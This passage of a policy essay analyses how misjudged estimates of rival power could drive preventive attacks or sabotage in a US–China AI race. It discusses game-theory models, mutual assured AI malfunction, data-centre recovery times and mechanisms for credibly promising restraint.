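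| "Missile gap", 1957 | 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s | 10 to 25 launchers in 1961 | A larger American missile programme |
| Soviet economy, late 1980s | Just over half the size of America's | About a third, by Angus Maddison's estimate | A stronger case for high American arms spending |
| Japanese economy, 1980s | Soon to be the world's leading economy | Less than 40% of America's size by 2002 | More support for trade restrictions |

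Germany's misjudgment of the Soviet Union was probably the most disastrous of these errors. German leaders had watched the Soviet army struggle against Finland in 1939–40, and Nazi racial ideas made them more inclined to expect an easy victory. The tank general Heinz Guderian wrote in his memoirs that Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's pre-war figure for Soviet tanks.

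The last two consequences are harder to establish. American governments had other reasons to spend heavily on defence in the 1980s, and American chipmakers and carmakers would have asked for protection regardless of the forecasts.

### Why the estimates were wrong

The simplest cause of these errors is that people assume a recent trend will continue. At its average pace from 1970 to 1995, Japan's economy would have matched America's at market exchange rates in about 2002. But much of that pace came from the rising yen. Paul Samuelson made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in his popular economics textbook. In the 1961 edition, he suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997, and in the 1980 edition he moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. But the Soviet Union was already running out of surplus farm workers to move into factories.

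Analysts also tend to count what they can see. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers flew past, circled round out of sight and flew past again, making the fleet look larger than it was. The Soviet economy was harder to assess, because the CIA could estimate the quantity of steel or tractors produced more easily than their quality. The Composite Index of National Capability has the same weakness. It ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1980s, when the Soviet economy was close to collapse.

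Secrecy leaves more room for fear and wishful thinking. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate from about the time of the Munich Agreement, notes that sending information abroad about the air force was high treason in Germany. It says that no subject produced wilder misstatements, and that claims of German superiority influenced opinion during the Munich crisis. A weak state may encourage such exaggeration to deter an attack. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages when his country had only a handful that could reach the United States. The bluff won him some attention, but it helped American politicians argue for a much larger missile force.

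Finally, the organizations that make estimates often have a stake in the answer. In 1961 the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, thought the Soviet Union had only a few. This doesn't mean anyone lied, because people can honestly choose the assumptions that suit them when the evidence is thin.

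Politicians can also misread a correct finding. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. It did so mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more to make than it had thought, not because it had found many more of them. The new figure meant that the Soviet economy was less efficient and under more strain, but many in Washington took it as proof of a bigger threat.

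### Measuring a lead in AI

AI makes most of these problems worse, partly because a rival can't test unreleased models. Suppose the best published Chinese model trails the best published American one by seven months, and American companies hold back their newest models for six months before release. The true lag would be 13 months, but Chinese officials would have no direct way of knowing. They might underestimate it because they see only the published models, or overestimate it because they assume the worst about the hidden ones.

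Public tests also stop working when models get too good at them. If two models answer 98% and 99% of the questions correctly, the difference may come from a few badly written questions. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, instead measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its test might not clearly distinguish a model that can manage 20-hour tasks from one that can manage 80-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, the second model would be eight months ahead. An error of that size is larger than the measured lag between American and Chinese models.

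Output statistics can't fill this gap, because they are published late and then revised. The revision to American growth for the third quarter of 2026 was larger than AI spending's entire contribution to growth in the first quarter. A new trend may take a year or more to stand out from such noise. If the leader grew at 30% and the rival at 3%, the leader's size relative to the rival would increase by 26% in that year. AI could also speed up research well before it raised output.

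The reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how quickly opinion can change. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that came close to OpenAI's best published one. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The widely repeated training cost of less than $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of an earlier model, and it left out research, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

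DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier without causing any panic. The later alarm fits Tessman and colleagues' account of leaders who keep an old estimate until a shock makes them abandon it. Americans who had assumed that China was years behind now worried that it had caught up at a tiny fraction of the cost. Some concluded that chip controls had failed, and others that the United States needed stricter ones. Investors corrected their mistake within months, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the end of June, but a government that had responded to the same mistake with an attack could not have undone the attack.

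Companies have their own reasons to influence estimates of a rival's growth. An AI company raising money gains from claiming rapid progress, and one that wants government contracts or lighter regulation gains from warning that China is close behind. Security officials in both countries hear such claims from people who know more about the technology than they do.

### Would better monitoring calm rivals?

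Monitoring helps most when a state's fear of its rival is unfounded. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union didn't have the lead in missiles that Americans had feared, and that America was ahead. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, monitoring can also deter a state from starting a secret weapons programme, because the state knows that its rival would find out. Peace in that case still depends on the rival's threat to attack.

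But accurate information about one side's strength can alarm the other. In October 1961 the American government announced how far ahead it was, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although its leaders knew by then that the original reason for the build-up was wrong.

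If a leader's advantage really is growing, monitoring will confirm its rivals' fears. Bell and Johnson's results suggest that this would make an attack more likely, so peace may sometimes last because rivals lack accurate information. For example, an accurate forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb would have given Americans who favoured a preventive war a stronger argument.

Rivals also need to know what the leader intends to do with its strength, which satellites can't show. *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that mild containment can help reveal these intentions. If a declining state imposes some limits on a rising one, a rising state with hostile aims gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, and in the model it is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war occurs in the model only when the declining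 state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own. But intentions can change with an election or a new leader, so a state that is sure of its rival's goals today may still worry about what they will be in ten years.

For AI, outsiders can already learn a fair amount about the physical build-up. Satellites can photograph data centres, and a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. But outsiders can't tell from this how good the models are or how efficiently they use the chips. Independent testers could find out if companies gave them access to unreleased models, and governments could share a summary of the results with their rivals. That would probably calm both sides if the lead was a few months and stable. If the lead was a year and growing, rivals would learn from the summary that they were running out of time, and the leader would have a strong reason to stop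 sharing it.

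## Attack, sabotage and assurance in an AI race

Rivals that expect a leader to pull far ahead through AI could sabotage its AI projects instead of starting a war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which he runs, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

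Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, summarize the deterrence idea of Hendrycks and his co-authors as a rule that any aggressive bid for AI dominance by one state would provoke preventive sabotage by the others. Hendrycks's group thinks sabotage would be fairly easy, so no state could expect such a bid to succeed. They also propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

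The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader gains its advantage. The United States and China have both kept building data centres, so the threat of sabotage hasn't deterred ordinary progress. Supporters can reply that it only needs to deter a final bid for dominance, but a rival would then have to recognize that bid in time to stop it.

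### What leaders would have to believe

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios in which AGI might change the balance of power. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, draws the same comparison for preventive attacks, which could be much more limited than a war.

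Under the bargaining model, a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a country trying to prevent one. The monopolist is probably strong enough to attack without intolerable losses, and it will lose its advantage if its rivals catch up. A country trying to prevent a monopoly is often the weaker side, and has to act before it knows how much AGI will matter. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack, but its forces were much weaker than those of a country with AI as powerful as its rivals fear would be.

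In 2026 the policy analyst Stokes considered a different case, in which the dominant state attacks a challenger about to overtake it. Stokes wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Those strikes could come before China had AGI, and American agencies would have to decide in advance what to attack and think through the consequences.

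Karl Mueller of RAND wrote a chapter on how to avert such attacks in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He stresses that what leaders expect from AGI matters more than what it can really do. Enthusiasts have claimed that AGI could provide weapons no rival can resist, a reliable defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate other countries' politics. A government that believed all of this might think losing the race would threaten its country's survival.

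Even a rival that believes AGI is powerful may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). If the rival assigns the same probability to each of these, given the ones before it, then multiplying the three gives its estimate of the chance that the United States will threaten its survival in this way. That estimate can be compared with the probabilities at which a declining state attacks in the bargaining model, about 17% in Fearon's version and 45% in Powell's.

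| Confidence in each belief | Chance that all three are true | Fearon's version | Powell's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | Wait | Wait |
| 70% | 34% | Attack | Wait |
| 80% | 51% | Attack | Attack |

The calculation leaves out nuclear weapons and assumes that a leader that doesn't use its advantage is no worse than one that never had it. But it shows why moderate doubts can keep the peace, and how quickly that protection could disappear if a few dramatic AI results raised all three estimates together.

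According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research implies that telling officials how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, though keeping them ignorant also seems unwise. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because bold claims attract investment, and he thinks these companies influence opinion more than the US government does.

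A rival must also think that attacking is better than its other options. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they can, and try to put it to better use. An attack could interrupt the research they wanted to copy. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, so copying looks like a better plan than war, at least while it remains possible.

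### How much time sabotage could buy

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A model that can do 60% of a researcher's work doesn't look very different from one that can do 50%, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. A government could wait for certainty and act too late, or act on an early warning and attack an ordinary commercial project.

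In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps is right that uncertainty leads to mistakes, but an open race would also show a losing country that it was losing, and a fast one would leave it less time to choose an alternative to force.

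The number of targets is another problem for MAIM. The same RAND researcher says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This matters less if the leader trains its best models at only a few sites. But the leader could move training to data centres that normally serve customers, so destroying the largest sites might delay a project without ending it.

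How long an attack delays a country depends partly on whether it disrupts the supply of new chips. Suppose the country's computing capacity doubles every year until a rival destroys part of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the country can replace its losses quickly, because the next year's chips would equal all the capacity it had before the attack. If the attack also disrupts supply, so that capacity still doubles yearly but from what is left, recovery takes longer.

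| Capacity destroyed | Time to regain the old level, chip supply intact | Time to regain it, doubling yearly from what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 40 months |

These times don't include rebuilding the data centres and their power supplies, which could add a year or more if the country had no spare sites. But the country would keep its researchers' knowledge and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. Most attacks would therefore delay the country by months, and only a very destructive one that also hit chip supply would delay it by years.

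A seven-month delay would still be very valuable to a rival seven months behind. Retaliation in kind might not deter the rival either. Mueller says that a state losing the race could be happy to accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for greater damage to the leader's, so the leader would need to threaten something worse. But the rival would have to keep attacking to hold the leader back for long, and it's hard to see how that would not lead to war.

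In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a conflict with the United States that had not started over AI. Mueller had warned about six months earlier that AI facilities could be attacked in such a war, for example one over Taiwan. The strikes are good evidence that a government at war will attack commercial data centres, but poor evidence that it would start a war to slow down AI. They also hit sites in small neighbouring countries rather than in the homeland of a nuclear power.

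### What nuclear retaliation changes

Nuclear weapons make a large attack on a leader far more dangerous for the attacker. In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, a declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 90%. But a risk of just over 3% that the attack would lead to a nuclear exchange would be enough to prevent it, if the harm to the declining state from that exchange equaled ten times the total value of the disputed prize.

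Limited sabotage might carry less risk. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which an attack has little chance of provoking a nuclear response, although neither side can be sure where it is. A secret attack is especially hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, but attacks small enough to hide will usually do less damage. The main weakness of MAIM as a way to stop a determined leader is that the sabotage a rival could safely carry out would probably cause only a short delay, while an attack large enough to delay the leader for years could start a nuclear war.

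A rival might accept that risk if it believed AI was about to make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that AI is unlikely to do this. To make nuclear retaliation impossible, a leader would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying them all at once would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no chance to rehearse the whole operation. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to work, would succeed only 37% of the time. Better AI could improve each step, but it couldn't supply the missing test data, and the rival could respond with decoys and better-hidden weapons.

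Fearon also doubts that rapid growth would let a leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons protect it quite well from invasion. He compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake. In the bargaining model, a rival's growth therefore worsens the terms a nuclear-armed state can get by much less than one would expect from the economic figures, so the state has less to gain from attacking early.

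This is a strong argument about invasion, but nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every consequence of falling behind. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over tariffs or access to chips, so the leading country could use its economy to get better terms on many smaller issues. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory of marginal importance, and that a state worried about its nuclear deterrent might take dangerous steps to protect it. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have much more to fear.

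Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders might disagree with him. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. That belief would be especially dangerous in a crisis, when each side might already fear an attack.

### Racing, sabotage and riding it out

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also used game theory to study why countries race, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their game, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and the other gets a smaller benefit when the technology spreads.

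A simplified example shows how both countries could end up worse off. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries use the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. Each country that accelerates also creates risks that lower both countries' payoffs by 1.

| | Rival uses the baseline strategy | Rival accelerates |
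|---|---|---|
| Own payoff from the baseline strategy | 7 | 4.2 |
| Own payoff from accelerating | 7.8 | 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets a payoff of 5 instead of the 7 it would get if neither did. If coming second were worth 9 instead of 4, because the loser could quickly copy the winner, neither would gain by accelerating. Technological diffusion can therefore reduce the incentive to race as well as narrow the leader's advantage, and a leader that blocks it gives its rivals more reason to accelerate.

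Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about risk. If leaders think the downsides of accelerated development outweigh the benefits of being first, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. This optimistically assumes that both countries see the same downsides and benefits. An American official who worries about losing control of AI would weigh them differently from a Chinese official who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

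*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. When they play the game once, cooperation would produce the most growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Possible "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. So does playing the game repeatedly, although repetition often helps players cooperate in simpler games. There is some room for cooperation once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

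Root's result looks like MAIM but is less comforting. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make sabotage unnecessary, whereas both sides carry it out in Root's one-round game. Real governments have so far done much less than this, perhaps because they fear retaliation or don't yet think the race will have a single winner.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens in the AI race rather than try to win it or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that neither an attack on its data centres nor a rival's breakthrough would be decisive. They take inspiration from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

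Most resilience measures, such as spare capacity, are more attractive than new weapons because they don't threaten anyone. But Mueller points out that a state can't both maximize its protection and stay vulnerable to reassure its rivals. If MAIM does restrain a leader, spreading out and hardening its data centres would weaken that restraint, and rivals might act before the work was finished. The benefit of resilience probably outweighs this danger for a leader that is only slightly ahead, but one that is pulling away quickly would need some other way to reassure its rivals.

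### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They identify two difficulties beyond the ordinary commitment problem. First, a penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today may be trivial once AI has made the United States much richer and stronger. Second, the country's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes what the current ones want.

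A leader can't prove its good intentions just by paying a cost now. Suppose it could gain 100 by exploiting its advantage later, and an attack by its rivals today would prevent this. An aggressive leader would spend 20 to look peaceful, since it would still come out 80 ahead. It would have even more reason to pay than a sincerely peaceful leader. Costs spread over future years have the same flaw if the leader pays them whatever it does. A promise is credible only if it makes exploitation less attractive when the time comes, or impossible.

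The table summarizes the main mechanisms that Patell and Guest discuss.

| Mechanism | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | A state that dominates the others may not need a good reputation |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | They would be less likely to order an attack | They can change their minds or lose their jobs |
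| More power for Congress over military action | Legislators could object before a first strike | Secret or very short operations might escape the rules |
| AI models that refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty | The government couldn't use them for an attack | Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably |
| Assets held in escrow by a third party | The leader would lose them if it broke its promise | The loss may be too small to matter |
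| Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | The leader couldn't use them to strike first | It is hard to define aggression precisely enough for a machine |

Changing American law would be the most familiar of these steps, but its effect would depend on the wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Patell and Guest also suggest closer oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. They acknowledge that this could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were about to arrive.

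Escrow addresses the commitment problem more directly. If a leader stood to gain 100 by breaking its promise but would lose assets worth 120, it would have a reason to keep its word whatever its intentions. Patell and Guest suggest putting AI chips in a foreign country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, unlike money that the United States would get back on a fixed date.

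It is hard to keep the penalty large enough. If a country put assets worth 10% of its GDP in escrow and then grew at 30% a year for ten years, the same assets would be worth less than 1% of its GDP. It would have to keep adding to them just as it had less need to please anyone. The host would also have to resist American pressure and act before the United States could take the chips back. Few countries could be trusted by both sides to do that.

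If the leader's AI systems couldn't help with an attack, rivals wouldn't need to trust its intentions. But they would have to verify that the systems they could see really lacked this ability and that the leader wasn't hiding others. They would also have to worry about weapons that harmless-looking systems had helped to invent, and about more dangerous systems that might follow. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think conventional arms control is unsuitable for AI because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart that effective inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring separate hardware. This would help with known weapons, but not much with a general research system in a secret data centre.

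Several modest measures together might be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest don't claim that the measures would reassure a rival that was certain of both, and they think the more radical ones, including escrow, are very unlikely to be politically acceptable today. A rival that was 80% confident that a decisive advantage was possible, and 80% confident that the United States would get one, would wait in Powell's version of the model if it put the chance of American aggression below about 70%. In Fearon's version, the chance would have to be below about 27%. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

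Even a fully credible promise of this kind would solve only part of the commitment problem. It would rule out threats to another state's survival, but a declining state also fears harsher terms on trade, technology or disputed territory. To remove that fear, the leader would probably also have to share some of its growth, for instance by guaranteeing rivals access to its AI, which would mean giving up part of the lead that made the promise necessary.

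### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Mueller had recommended such talks the year before, to look for shared interests in reducing risk and make the status quo a little more acceptable to both sides. Fearon thinks the two countries have a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The benefits of open biological research would make an agreement harder to write and verify than a nuclear one.

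Talks alone can't solve the commitment problem, because an aggressive government can offer the same private assurances as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest still think regular meetings would let each government notice if the other's aims were changing, find out whether its own promises were believable, and negotiate promises that require greater sacrifices. Free conversation halved the rate of fighting in the Nanjing experiment. Governments have far more to lose than the students in that experiment, and more reason to lie, but an established channel would be useful if one government mistook a data centre accident for sabotage.
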